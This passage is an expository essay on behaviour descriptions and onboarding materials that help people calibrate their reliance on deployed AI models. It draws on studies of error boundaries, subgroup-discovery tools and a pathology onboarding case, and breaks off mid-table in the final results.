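# Behaviour descriptions and user onboarding for deployed AI models

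## What behaviour descriptions and onboarding are meant to change

In hospitals, courts and banks, many AI models make recommendations to a person who decides. For example, a doctor may have to decide whether a patient should join a costly outpatient programme. A classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) uses the patient's records to estimate whether he will be back in hospital within 30 days, and gives her a recommendation that she can accept or overrule. She may know that the patient does not take his medicine, which is not in the records, while the classifier draws on the latest test results and trends. Each can be right where the other is wrong, and a wrong recommendation looks just like a right one. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Beyond Accuracy* and point out that the doctor can err either by trusting the classifier when it is wrong or by distrusting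 it when it is correct.

A behaviour description is a short statement that tells users how a model performs, or tends to act, on a recognisable subgroup of cases. The term comes from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). The paper's examples include a spam filter that wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time and a captioning system that often describes mountain climbing as skiing. Similarly, a doctor might be told that a classifier often errs on young patients with low blood pressure. Onboarding is structured training on a particular AI tool, before or during a person's first use of it. The doctor might review past patients, guess whether the classifier was right about each one, and then find out whether it was.

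Both interventions leave the model unchanged. Developers who know where a model fails would presumably rather repair it, but often they can't, or can't do so soon. In interviews by Holstein and colleagues, which Cabrera and colleagues cite, practitioners said that fixing one problem could cause new, unrelated failures. The extra training data that a repair needs can also be expensive or hard to find. In the meantime, developers can tell users about the failure.

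Behaviour descriptions and onboarding differ from explanations in the sense of "explainable AI". An explanation shows why the model gave a particular output. For the doctor, it might list the test results that pushed the prediction up. A behaviour description covers the outputs the model tends to give over many similar cases. Users can have both, but a list of influential test results doesn't show the doctor how often the classifier is wrong about such patients. Cabrera and colleagues also cite several studies in which explanations made people rely more on an AI whether it was right or wrong. Bansal and colleagues complain that inspecting an explanation can take as long as solving the task from scratch.

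### Appropriate reliance

Relying too much or too little on automation is a problem older than machine learning. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people use autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machinery, opens with examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, putting the benefits of automation at risk. Researchers now usually call accepting wrong AI output overreliance and rejecting correct AI output underreliance. Appropriate reliance means following the AI where it is more likely than the user to be right, and overruling it where it is not.

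These definitions are slightly mismatched, because overreliance and underreliance depend on whether a given output was wrong or right, while appropriate reliance depends on probabilities. Suppose that, on some group of patients, a classifier is right 95% of the time and a doctor is right 80% of the time. If she defers to the classifier, she will sometimes accept a wrong answer, but deferring is still the better policy. Lee and See likewise allow that relying on imperfect automation may be appropriate even though some outcomes will be bad.

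Lee and See define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that the machine will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and has something to lose. Trust is well calibrated when its level matches what the machine can do. But trust can be well calibrated on average and still be of little use. A doctor who knows only that her classifier is 84% accurate may trust it to the right degree overall and have no idea which patients it is likely to get wrong. Lee and See therefore also ask for resolution, meaning that trust rises and falls with differences in capability, and for specificity, meaning that trust attaches to a particular function or situation instead of the whole system. Behaviour descriptions are mainly meant to improve resolution and specificity.

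Some older evidence suggests that behaviour descriptions and onboarding could change users' trust and reliance. In the studies that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant one, and people kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. Training also made air traffic controllers' trust in a decision aid more appropriate when the aid's reliability varied with the situation. About two decades ago, Lee and See gave designers advice close to a specification for behaviour descriptions and onboarding, which was to show how past performance depends on the situation and to train operators on how situations affect the machine's capability.

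### Mental models and error boundaries

Both interventions try to change the user's mental model, meaning her working beliefs about what the AI does well and where and how it fails. In the 1980s, the design researcher Don Norman gave the standard account of how people form such beliefs. As he explains in *Design as Communication*, the designer has one model of the product and the user forms another, and the designer can communicate with the user only through the "system image", which is the product itself plus its manuals and help pages. People use a product successfully when the two models agree.

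Cabrera and colleagues adapt this picture to AI, where its account of the designer no longer holds. A developer who trains a model on data has not decided how it will treat young patients with low blood pressure, and has to find out by testing, much as an outsider would. Once she has done so, a behaviour description lets her tell users directly what she found, so they don't have to infer the pattern from the product.

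Norman's essay also suggests an objection to behaviour descriptions. He argues that people need reasons as well as methods, because someone who has memorised a procedure without a reason for it cannot improvise when things go wrong. A behaviour description doesn't explain why the model behaves as it does. A doctor who has heard that the classifier errs on young patients with low blood pressure, but not why, has little basis for judging whether it will also err on a middle-aged patient with low blood pressure.

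*From Use to Oversight* (2026), a study of AI writing assistants, cites a distinction between functional mental models, which represent how a system could be used, and structural ones, which describe how it works. Bansal and colleagues focus only on when the system errs, which they call its error boundary. If a model $h$ gives the output $h(x)$ for a case $x$, the error boundary is a function $f(x, h(x))$ that is "true" where the output is correct and "false" where it is not. The user's mental model is a second function, $m(x')$, which marks the cases where she trusts the AI to be correct. The prime on $x'$ indicates that the features the user sees may differ from those the model uses. Cases that differ for the model can then look identical to the user, and its failures among them will seem random to her.

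Bansal and colleagues then ran experiments to see which error boundaries people can learn from experience alone. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 25 for each condition, to play a game in which they judged whether objects of different shapes, sizes and colours on an assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object, and the worker could accept it or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing, so accepting paid off only when Marvin was right more than 80% of the time. The rule for defects was random, so workers couldn't get better at the task itself and could score highly only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

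Workers learned as the rounds went by, and the gap between their earnings and the best possible earnings shrank. Marvin was wrong on every small circle, and one worker discovered this in stages. She first learned to overrule it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones before learning to overrule it on those too. She made one more mistake on a small red circle before she recognized the overall pattern. Most of her wrong decisions came before round 45.

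How well people did depended on the shape of the errors:

- Simple boundaries were easier. Teams scored higher when Marvin failed on one combination of two features (red and square, say) than when it failed on either of two such combinations.
- More visible features made the task harder, since there were more candidate patterns to rule out.
- Consistency mattered a good deal, and so did the side on which the noise fell. In some conditions Marvin was never wrong outside the pattern, and inside it was wrong 100%, 85% or 70% of the time. There the share of workers choosing the best action rose over time and reached 100%, though more slowly as the errors became less regular. In another condition Marvin was wrong 85% of the time inside the pattern and 15% of the time outside it. There the share stayed near 50%.

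That last result is the most striking, but it needs careful interpretation. The two-sided condition was less rewarding as well as more confusing. Outside the pattern, accepting Marvin's answer was worth 4 cents when it never erred there, but only 1 cent on average when it erred 15% of the time, so workers had less reason to find the best policy. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, so the learning curves probably overstate how well the average worker did.

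Still, the experiments are decent evidence for telling users where a model errs. Workers learned clean error patterns by experience, but this took dozens of rounds and a run of losses, even though the game showed the result after every move. The doctor waits up to 30 days to find out whether a patient comes back. In the two-sided condition, which the workers failed to learn, a single sentence might have given them most of what they needed. Someone who knows that Marvin errs on 85% of small circles and 15% of everything else can work out the best policy at once. Bansal and colleagues did not test whether telling workers this would help. They recommended that developers choose models whose errors are simple and regular, even if those models are slightly less accurate.

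### What good switching is worth

Suppose that a user knows where the AI is better than she is and where it is worse. How much does that gain her? Divide the cases into subgroups. Subgroup $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of all cases, the AI's accuracy on it is $a_g$, and the user's own accuracy is $h_g$. If she always goes with whichever of the two is better on that subgroup, the expected accuracy is

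$$\sum_g p_g \max(a_g, h_g).$$

Suppose that on common cases, which make up 80% of the total, the AI is 95% accurate and the user is 80% accurate. On the remaining 20%, the AI is 40% accurate and the user is 70% accurate.

| Policy | Common cases (80%) | Hard cases (20%) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the AI | 95% | 40% | 84% |
| Work alone | 80% | 70% | 78% |
| Switch | 95% | 70% | 90% |

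Switching beats both the AI and the unaided user, which researchers call complementarity. The six-point gain over always following the AI comes entirely from the hard cases, which are a fifth of the total and where the user is 30 points more accurate. If she were only 40% accurate there, like the AI, the gain would be zero however well she understood the AI's weakness. By this arithmetic, a behaviour description is useful only if someone can do better than the model where the model is weak.

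The formula assumes that the user can recognise the subgroup, but real descriptions will be too fuzzy for her to do so perfectly. Suppose she spots only half of the hard cases, which loses 3 of the 6 points, and also mistakes a quarter of the common cases for hard ones and overrules the AI there. Each of those needless overrulings replaces 95% accuracy with 80%, and because the common cases are so numerous, together they lose another 3 points. She is back at 84%, the same as if she had never read the description.

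The user also has to know her own accuracy, which a description of the AI doesn't tell her. Lee and See report an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in the automation, even though its performance was based on their own behaviour and was exactly as good. A user with that bias could read an accurate description of one of the AI's weaknesses and overrule the AI in cases where she is even less accurate.

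The other assumption, that the user's own accuracy stays at the 70% in the table after she sees the AI's answer, is doubtful. Cabrera and colleagues ran an experiment with 225 participants in which one task was to name bird species, and the mock AI was usually wrong about two similar woodpeckers. On those birds, participants who saw the AI's answer did worse than participants who had no AI, but participants who also saw a behaviour description did not. So seeing a wrong answer does seem to make people more likely to give it, at least in some kinds of case, and a description may help partly by protecting a skill the user already had.

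The formula can also understate what is possible. If there are only two possible answers and the AI is right 20% of the time on some subgroup, a user who knows this can reverse the AI's answers and be right 80% of the time, whatever her own skill. The formula is best read as the value of choosing between two fixed sources, not as a ceiling on what a person with an AI can achieve.

### Four outcomes that can come apart

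Studies of these interventions measure several different things, and people often slide from one to another. It helps to keep four of them separate.

*Stated trust* is how much users say they trust the AI, usually on a rating scale, while *reliance* is how much they actually follow its output. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual ways of measuring reliance. The simplest is agreement, the share of cases in which the user's final answer matches the AI's, but this includes cases where the user would have given the same answer anyway. To avoid this problem, researchers can measure switch fraction by asking users for an answer before showing them the AI's, then counting how often they change theirs to match. For numerical estimates, the weight of advice measures how far users move from their first estimate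 towards the AI's. For example, someone who first guesses 100, sees the AI's 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway.

*Team accuracy* is how often the final decision is right. The fourth outcome, the *ability to predict failures*, is how well the user can tell, before seeing the result, whether the AI will get a case right. It is the most direct test of the user's mental model. In the Marvin game, reliance was a good proxy for this ability because the compute button supplied a correct answer and the worker had no reason to press it except expecting the AI to be wrong. Outside such a game, reliance is a less reliable proxy because a user may foresee a failure but have no better answer.

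The worked example shows that these measures need not change together. Suppose a user at first overrules the AI on a fifth of all cases, picked more or less at random, and her accuracy is 82.8%. After training she still overrules it on a fifth of cases, but now they are the hard ones, and her accuracy is 90%. Her overall rate of reliance is unchanged, and she might well give the same trust rating as before. Now suppose a user who always follows the AI receives a vague warning that it makes mistakes. If she then overrules it on a random half of all cases, her trust and reliance have both fallen, which may look like healthy scepticism, but her accuracy has dropped from 84% to 81%. A user who is no better than the AI on the hard cases could learn to predict its failures perfectly without making any more correct decisions.

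Cabrera and colleagues found something like the first pattern. In two of three tasks, participants who had the AI with behaviour descriptions were more accurate than participants who worked alone, but participants who had the AI without descriptions were not. Yet the two AI groups' questionnaire ratings did not differ significantly on trust in the AI, its helpfulness or their likelihood of using it again. A developer who relied on the questionnaire would have concluded that the descriptions had no effect.

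Lee and See's account of trust gives a reason to expect such gaps. In it, beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator who trusts a machine may not have time to engage it, or may be confident enough in her own ability to do the task without it. Because trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it, a change in trust alone is weak evidence that anyone is using the tool better.

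All of these measures are harder to apply to large language models. Ibrahim and colleagues note that agreement and switch fraction require an output that is right or wrong and a moment when the user accepts or rejects it. A person drafting a report with a chatbot may keep one paragraph, reject a claim in the next and ask for a third version, and the chatbot's framing may influence her even if she keeps none of its words. The researchers suggest tracking, among other things, how much of the output remains in the final text, whether users check sources, and whether they achieve their goals.

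Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that calibrating trust makes sense only where the question is settled and has a known correct answer. They describe a hiker at a fork in the trail with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Whether she was right to trust the tool about distance has little to do with whether she decided well, since she could also have waited, turned back or asked someone more experienced.

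This seems right as a limit on the method, and particularly on the switching formula, which needs a value for $a_g$ and so a way of scoring answers. The method can still be used widely, because a great many deployed models give answers that somebody can later check. But it covers only part of the decision facing the doctor described at the start. The hospital can record whether her patient returns within 30 days. Whether he should have a place in a costly programme also depends on whether the programme would help him and who else needs the place, and the doctor still has to decide that even if she knows exactly when the classifier errs.

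## How developers find patterns worth telling users

Suppose a hospital's classifier often errs on young patients with low blood pressure. To find this pattern so that doctors can be warned, the developer starts by running the classifier on past patients whose outcomes she knows. She then divides the patients into subgroups by age, blood pressure, ward or anything else in the records, and measures the classifier's accuracy on each. Where accuracy is low, she reads individual cases to look for a shared feature that might explain the errors. Finally, she checks whether the pattern holds for patients she hasn't looked at yet. If it does, she has a candidate for a behaviour description.

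Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues, in *What Did My AI Learn?*, treat finding patterns in a model's behaviour as sensemaking, the process of organising a mass of material and testing the patterns that seem to be in it. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists the four steps of their framework: collect cases and outputs, group them, form hypotheses and assess them. Cabrera and colleagues used the framework to design AIFinnity, a tool for analysing models that work with images and text, and watched 10 data scientists use it to pick an image-captioning model. The participants found and validated a range of behaviours, and the workflow matched how they already thought. The study provides weaker evidence about how many patterns they missed. Cabrera also led the research on behaviour descriptions and on two other tools discussed here, Zeno and Deblinder,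 so much of the evidence comes from one group of researchers testing its own designs.

### Looking by hand

For *Zeno* (2023), Cabrera, Fu and colleagues interviewed 18 people who build or deploy machine learning models. All 18 tried to raise their models' overall scores, but they also tested the models on real uses because a good score didn't guarantee a good product. Ten built special test sets to see how common a suspected failure was. The other eight did no detailed testing of this kind, but all wished they could.

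Zeno, the tool that came out of these interviews, takes a dataset, a function that runs the model and a function that scores its outputs. The developer can add functions that compute new features, such as the loudness of a recording, or alter the cases, for example by adding noise. Zeno displays the cases beside charts of their features. If she selects the quiet recordings on a chart, she immediately sees the model's score on them. She can then save them as a subgroup and set a minimum score for that subgroup that future versions of the model should meet.

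Four practitioners tried Zeno on models from their own work, in one-hour sessions that began with an interview. One had a model that detects which way a person is speaking, so that the right smart speaker responds. The practitioner quickly confirmed that the model worked very well at one, two and three metres but much worse at five. This finding is nearly a behaviour description, because users can tell when they are on the far side of a room.

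Another participant was auditing a model that looks for breast cancer lesions in small patches of mammograms. It was 80% accurate, but the images came with little other information to group them by. On the advice of medical imaging researchers, the participant computed dozens of new features from the images and found that the model did significantly worse on dense breast tissue. Human radiologists also do worse on dense tissue, and Zeno measures only the model's performance, so it isn't clear that radiologists should overrule the model there.

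Practitioners in these sessions found plausible patterns quickly, but the sessions had no comparison group and were too short to show whether the patterns would last. The patterns people find also depend on their tools. In *Sensemaking in User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, 60 participants looked for gender bias in an image-captioning model. A tool for masking parts of an image helped them test particular visual cues, while a tool for filtering captions revealed broader differences in gendered language. Two equally careful developers using different tools could therefore describe the same model differently.

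### Automatic search

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) presents Slice Finder, a tool for developers who don't know in advance which subgroups to check. Given a trained model and a table of cases with correct answers, it tries subgroups such as "education = doctorate" or "country = Germany and gender = male" and returns a short list of those on which the model does worse than on the other cases. It lists subgroups with few conditions and many members first, because they are easier to understand and affect more people.

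A subgroup has to pass two tests to make the list. The difference must be statistically significant, and it must also be large enough. Slice Finder measures its size as

$$\phi = \sqrt{2}\times\frac{\psi_S-\psi_{S'}}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_{S'}^2}},$$

where $\psi_S$ is the model's average loss (its penalty for bad predictions) on the subgroup, $\psi_{S'}$ is its average loss on everyone else, and the $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances of the individual losses. A value of 1 means that the two groups differ by about one standard deviation. Chung and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000:

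| Subgroup | People | Average loss | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30,000 | 0.35 | n/a |
| High-school graduates | 9,800 | 0.33 | −0.05 |
| Bachelor's degree | 5,000 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Master's degree | 1,600 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Doctorate | 400 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

A perfect model would have a loss of 0, and one that gave everybody a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. This model's loss of 0.56 on people with doctorates is therefore closer to that of blind guessing than to its own average. But the loss is unsuitable for a behaviour description because it depends on how confident the model was as well as on how often it was wrong. Users need the error rate, which the developer has to work out separately.

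Slice Finder needs a table with meaningful columns, which a folder of X-rays doesn't have. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes models that were supposed to detect collapsed lungs but relied on the presence of a chest drain, which doctors typically use to treat the condition. These models often err on patients without drains, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal. If the hospital's data doesn't record whether a drain is visible, no column would reveal the problem.

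The Domino method takes a set of images, their correct labels and a model's predictions. It first uses a separate model to turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that places it near images and phrases with similar meanings. It then looks for regions of similar images where the original model performs badly. Finally, it uses the same numerical space to generate a phrase for each region, which gives the developer a suggested name for that group of images.

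Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each setting they knew of at least one subgroup on which the model did badly. Domino identified 36% of these subgroups, while earlier methods identified 23% at most, and it generated the subgroup's exact name in 35% of settings. Because Domino missed most of the known subgroups, a developer who runs it and finds nothing has little evidence that there is nothing to find. The test was also fairly lenient. It counted how many of the ten images that best fitted Domino's group belonged to the known subgroup. A radiologist with a borderline case would need to know where the subgroup ends, and she may not be able to work that out from ten clear examples.

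In some settings, the researchers gave the subgroup an unusually high share of wrong labels because they had seen this problem in real data. If a developer's test data have the same flaw, some of the model's apparent errors may be correct answers, and a description based on them would teach users to overrule the model when it is right. Someone who knows the subject should therefore check the labels first.

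Slice Finder and Domino both look for subgroups where a model does badly. Cabrera and colleagues note that behaviour descriptions could also cover areas where the model does much better than people. A search for errors won't find those areas.

### Constructed tests and failure reports

If the available data lacks the cases that matter, the developer can sometimes create them. CheckList, which Cabrera and colleagues cite as an example, tests language-processing models by altering their inputs. The developer supplies texts, a way of altering them and a rule for how the output should or shouldn't change, then counts how often the model breaks the rule. For instance, she might change the gender of the people in product reviews and check that the model still classifies each review the same way, as positive or negative. She doesn't need to know the right answer, because if the two classifications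 of a review differ, at least one is wrong.

Such tests take little effort, so she can run thousands of them. However, the failure rate on constructed texts may differ from the rate on users' actual texts. If a model fails on 30% of invented sentences with double negatives, its developer can tell users that it sometimes misreads double negatives, but not that it gets 30% of such reviews wrong.

Users can also report failures. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, trained a model that was over 99% accurate at detecting whether people in portraits were wearing glasses. They showed crowd workers some of the images it got wrong, asked why it might have failed, and collected 163 answers. Their tool, Deblinder, extracts key phrases from such reports and places related phrases close together on a map. The developer groups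 similar reports, forms a hypothesis from them, and tests it by running the model on new images or by editing an old one. For example, the developer might darken a pair of clear frames to see if the model then detects the glasses.

Of ten practitioners who tried Deblinder, seven suspected that the model failed on glasses with thin, clear or no rims, five suspected dark or tinted lenses, and four suspected covered eyes. This agreement suggests that Deblinder brings out the main themes in the reports, but the researchers give two reasons why those themes could be wrong. First, people are guessing at causes, and the model might have failed on glasses with clear frames because their owners wore them low on the nose. Second, every report is about an error, so the reports don't show how often the model succeeds on similar images.

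Errors alone can't show whether there is a pattern, because they leave out the cases the model got right. Suppose the model is wrong about 1% of people who wear glasses, and 40% of those errors involve clear frames. If a tenth of wearers have clear frames, the error rate for them is 0.4 × 1% ÷ 0.1, or 4%. If 40% of wearers have clear frames, it is 1%, the same as for other wearers, and there is no pattern. Even a 4% error rate may not be worth telling users about. Cabrera and colleagues recommend limiting behaviour descriptions to behaviours that are common or have serious consequences.

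When outputs are open-ended, asking *how* the model went wrong works better than asking why. The researchers collected 55 such reports on an image-captioning model, which showed that the model often described standing dogs as holding a frisbee, whether or not there was one. A developer could pass that on to users almost word for word. The same approach might suit chatbots, which often have no accuracy figure to report, but it catches only mistakes people can see. Practitioners in the study expected it to work poorly for financial data, for example.

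### Telling real patterns from chance

Suppose that a developer tests a model on 25 cases from some subgroup and it gets 15 right. Its measured accuracy is 60%, but a different 25 cases would probably have given a different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For a measured accuracy $\hat p$ on $n$ cases, it runs between the two values of

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

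with $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. For 15 out of 25, that gives about 41% to 77%. For 150 out of 250, which is also 60%, it gives about 54% to 66%.

This difference can affect what the user should do. If she is 70% accurate on these cases herself, the smaller test doesn't show whether she should follow the model or overrule it, but the larger test indicates that she should overrule it.

The interval also assumes that the developer chose the subgroup before she saw the results. Usually she has looked at many subgroups and picked out the worst. If she tests 200 subgroups at the usual 5% threshold and none of them really differ, about 10 will still look significantly worse by chance. Chung and colleagues point out that even 8 tests carry a 34% risk of at least one false alarm. Testing 200 subgroups is not unusual, because a table with ten features of five values each contains 50 subgroups with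 one condition and 1,125 with two.

A developer who checks many subgroups can get a result like the earlier 15 out of 25 by chance. If the model is really 84% accurate on every subgroup, the chance that it gets 15 or fewer right in any given subgroup of 25 cases is only about 0.35%. But if she checks 200 separate subgroups of that size, the chance that this happens in at least one of them is about 50%. That subgroup would have a measured accuracy of 60% or less and a Wilson interval entirely below 84%, even though the model's true accuracy on it is 84%. With 250 cases in each subgroup, a measured accuracy that low would practically never occur by chance.

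One remedy is to demand stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. Slice Finder does this with a procedure that limits the share of false patterns among those it reports. *AutoSlicer* (2022), a more recent method of the same kind, also sets a minimum subgroup size. A simpler remedy is to test the flagged subgroups again on new cases. On average, only one in 20 chance patterns would pass a second test at the 5% level. The second test also gives a fairer estimate of a subgroup's accuracy, because the subgroup was flagged for its low accuracy on the first.

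Collecting new cases can take a lot of work. If a subgroup makes up 1% of all cases, a developer has to collect about 25,000 to get 250 from it. Deblinder includes an image search that lets developers look for photographs of the subgroup directly. This takes much less work, but photographs from the web may differ from those taken where the model is used, such as at passport control.

A developer who finds a pattern by searching should normally confirm it before telling users. If she chose the subgroup in advance and has 25 cases, she can tell users that the model seems less accurate there than usual, without giving a percentage. With 250 new cases, she can tell them that it is right about 60% of the time. Serious harms justify an exception. If a model seems to miss collapsed lungs in patients who have no chest drain, she should warn radiologists without waiting for hundreds of missed cases,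 and tell them that the evidence is preliminary.

### Why not fix the model instead?

Cabrera and colleagues give several reasons why a developer may not repair a failure she knows about. Data can be expensive, and a repair can cause new failures. They cite a study by Hopkins and Booth in which practitioners avoided or limited updates for fear of breaking their models. They also note that developers had known for years about biases and failures of basic logic in language models without being able to remove them.

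This reply is most convincing when the people who find the failure don't control the model. One practitioner whom Cabrera and colleagues interviewed for Zeno worked on speech training and relied on Google's transcription service. After an update, the service stopped picking up filler words such as "um", which the product needed. The team couldn't retrain Google's model and eventually switched to Amazon's. A hospital that has bought a classifier is in a similar position, though changing suppliers may take it far longer.

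The reply is much weaker when the problem is easy to fix. In the glasses study, Cabrera and colleagues added 673 images from the web to the training data, many of them showing the clear glasses and covered faces that the practitioners had identified. At almost every size of training set they tried, the model did better than one trained with 644 extra ordinary portraits. The benefit shrank as the training set grew, so a few hundred images may do little for a model trained on a very large dataset. But a team that could collect them in a week and instead published a permanent warning about clear frames would be using the description as an excuse. The participant who audited the mammogram model found that it had been trained on many patches of empty background, and cleaning up the training data seems a better response than a note to radiologists.

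Other failures mostly persist even when users act on a description of them. Buolamwini and Gebru found that facial classification models performed significantly worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Staff who know this can and should check darker-skinned women's results by hand, but these women will still face more checks and longer waits than everyone else until somebody improves the model or stops using it.

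## Building the materials with developers and professional users

The audit of the mammogram model showed where the model was weak, but not whether radiologists would do better on those cases. A useful behaviour description usually needs knowledge from several people. Developers know what the model takes in, how they tested it and where it failed. Radiologists know which decisions are hard and which mistakes do the most harm. A designer, if the team has one, can condense this into a description that a busy person can read once and remember.

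Developers may expect professional users to do most of the interpreting. Those who took part in *Developer Insights into Designing AI-Based Computer Perception Tools* (2025) thought clinicians should interpret the output, use it to make decisions about care and explain it to patients. To help them, the developers wanted to offer a short summary for fast-paced settings and more detail for complex cases. That seems sensible, but someone still has to decide what goes into the summary. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) describes how 14 participants approached this kind of problem by trying to break vague user needs down into specific pieces of information. For example, a request for help understanding why the AI disagrees with the user became a comparison of the AI's reasoning with the user's.

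### What pathologists wanted to know

The best-known study of what professionals want to know before they use an AI is *Hello AI* (2019), by Cai, Winter and colleagues at Google. They interviewed 21 pathologists, doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples, before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted far more than the reasons for each prediction. They also wanted to know some basic facts about the model before they started, which the team later sorted into four kinds:

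- *Capabilities and limitations*: how well it performs overall, and on the kinds of case that people find difficult.
- *Functionality*: what information it uses, such as whether it has the patient's history.
- *Medical point of view*: who supplied the "correct" grades that it learned from, and whether it tends to grade cancers as more or less severe than others would.
- *Design objective*: what its developers optimised it for. They might have wanted it to miss as few tumours as possible, for instance, or to make up for common human errors.

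The pathologists compared this with what they know about colleagues they ask for second opinions. If a colleague grades severely, her high grades are weaker evidence of a dangerous cancer than someone else's, and her low grades are more reassuring. The same is true of an AI, but an overall accuracy figure doesn't show whether it tends to grade severely or leniently.

The comparison with a colleague can also mislead. A human expert who is good at the hardest cases rarely makes absurd mistakes on easy ones, but an AI may. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), researchers designing a review screen with clinicians told the clinicians to think of the AI as a resident (a doctor in training) checking in by text. This probably helped the clinicians imagine the work, but it may also have led them to expect the kinds of mistakes a resident makes.

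*Hello AI* is good evidence of what one group of specialists asked for, but interviews can't show whether pathologists who get this information make better decisions.

### Google's attempt to supply the answers

Two years later, in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, the same researchers (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) described their team's attempt to answer these questions for a real assistant, a model that finds and grades prostate cancer in biopsies. The model marks its predictions on the digital slide, and the pathologist can hide them. The researchers argue that the onboarding materials became a "boundary object", something that people with different expertise can all work from.

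The team put the materials in a slide deck. It contained instructions for the software and described the training data, what the model does and doesn't take as input, the qualifications of the pathologists who had labelled the data, and the model's strengths and weaknesses compared with those of general pathologists. It also suggested strategies for using the assistant. Much of this was hard to write because the team didn't have the information.

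Strategy was the most difficult part. The team had standard performance figures for the model, but pathologists didn't know how to act on them, partly because they didn't know their own accuracy on the same kinds of case. The engineers had already begun comparing the model with unassisted pathologists for another purpose, and the comparison showed that the model was particularly helpful in telling grade group 1, the least severe, from grade group 2. Showing pathologists these results wasn't enough, because they wanted to start from their own first impression. For example, if they thought a case was grade group 2, they wanted to know how likely it was that they were grading too high.

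An invented example shows why this is a separate question from the model's accuracy. Suppose 60 of 100 biopsies are really grade group 1 and 40 are grade group 2. A pathologist correctly grades 75% of the milder group 1 cancers and 90% of the more severe group 2 cancers, so most of her mistakes are over-grading. The AI correctly grades 90% of each group, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers.

| Disagreement | Number of biopsies | How often the AI is right |
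|---|---|---|
| She thinks group 2, the AI predicts group 1 | about 17 | 79% |
| She thinks group 1, the AI predicts group 2 | about 8 | 44% |

The AI is equally accurate on both grades, yet the pathologist should usually defer to it when it gives the lower grade and slightly favour her own judgement when it gives the higher one. Few people could work that out from a list of accuracy figures. In practice, the same biopsies may be difficult for both the pathologist and the AI, so a team should measure how often each is right when they disagree instead of calculating it as I have here.

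The advice in the slide deck was one-sided in the same way. If pathologists were unsure between the two groups and the AI predicted group 1, they should carefully consider its suggestion, to avoid over-grading.

Pathologists also asked about types of tissue they find difficult, such as crushed samples. The team couldn't answer because the experts who labelled the data had recorded the cancer's grade but not these subtypes. More labelling would take a lot of experts' time, and the team paid for it only when the model stopped improving and the engineers thought that targeting its typical errors might help. The new labels served that purpose and also helped answer the pathologists' question, which had not been enough to prompt the labelling on its own.

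Other information was scattered among the engineers, who had built different parts of the model and each knew about some of its oddities, so the team had to collect it from everyone. For example, the model sometimes split a single gland in two and marked one half as cancerous and the other as healthy, which a pathologist would never do. The team found it best to tell pathologists that the model had learned to associate visual patterns with disease and had not been taught biology, and then to show them one or two bewildering mistakes. This partly meets Norman's demand for reasons as well as methods. A pathologist who knows why such mistakes happen has a better chance of recognising one that the slides don't show.

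The wording of questions also affected the answers. The researchers made a list for engineers to fill in and tried it on another team. When asked what the model's inputs were, an engineer wrote "images and metadata". The researchers then asked which inputs a doctor would normally consider that the model does not receive, and which inputs it receives that the user can't see. The engineer then explained, among other things, that the model had not learned from the progression of disease over time, a limitation a doctor can act on.

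The pathologists' reactions also led the team to change the model. The pathologists minded missed tumours much more than false alarms, because they would review anything the AI marked but might not look again at what it passed over. The team retuned the model to miss less tumour and collected more examples of the cases pathologists found tricky. Such retuning usually produces more false alarms, so any description written beforehand would need rechecking.

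### How the pathologists used the materials

Twenty pathologists then graded biopsies with and without the assistant. They read the slide deck before they began and received a short summary of it in each of the eight review weeks. With the AI, they agreed more often with specialists' grades and worked faster. But the study compared using the AI after onboarding with not using it, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the onboarding.

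Seventeen of the pathologists gave feedback at the end. Many said that the advice about grade groups 1 and 2 was the most valuable part, and several described reconsidering a diagnosis because of it. When asked what they remembered, nine brought up this advice and eight did not. Cai and colleagues compared the accuracy of the two groups:

| Group | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled the advice (9) | 71% | 78% |
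| Did not bring it up (8) | 69% | 72% |

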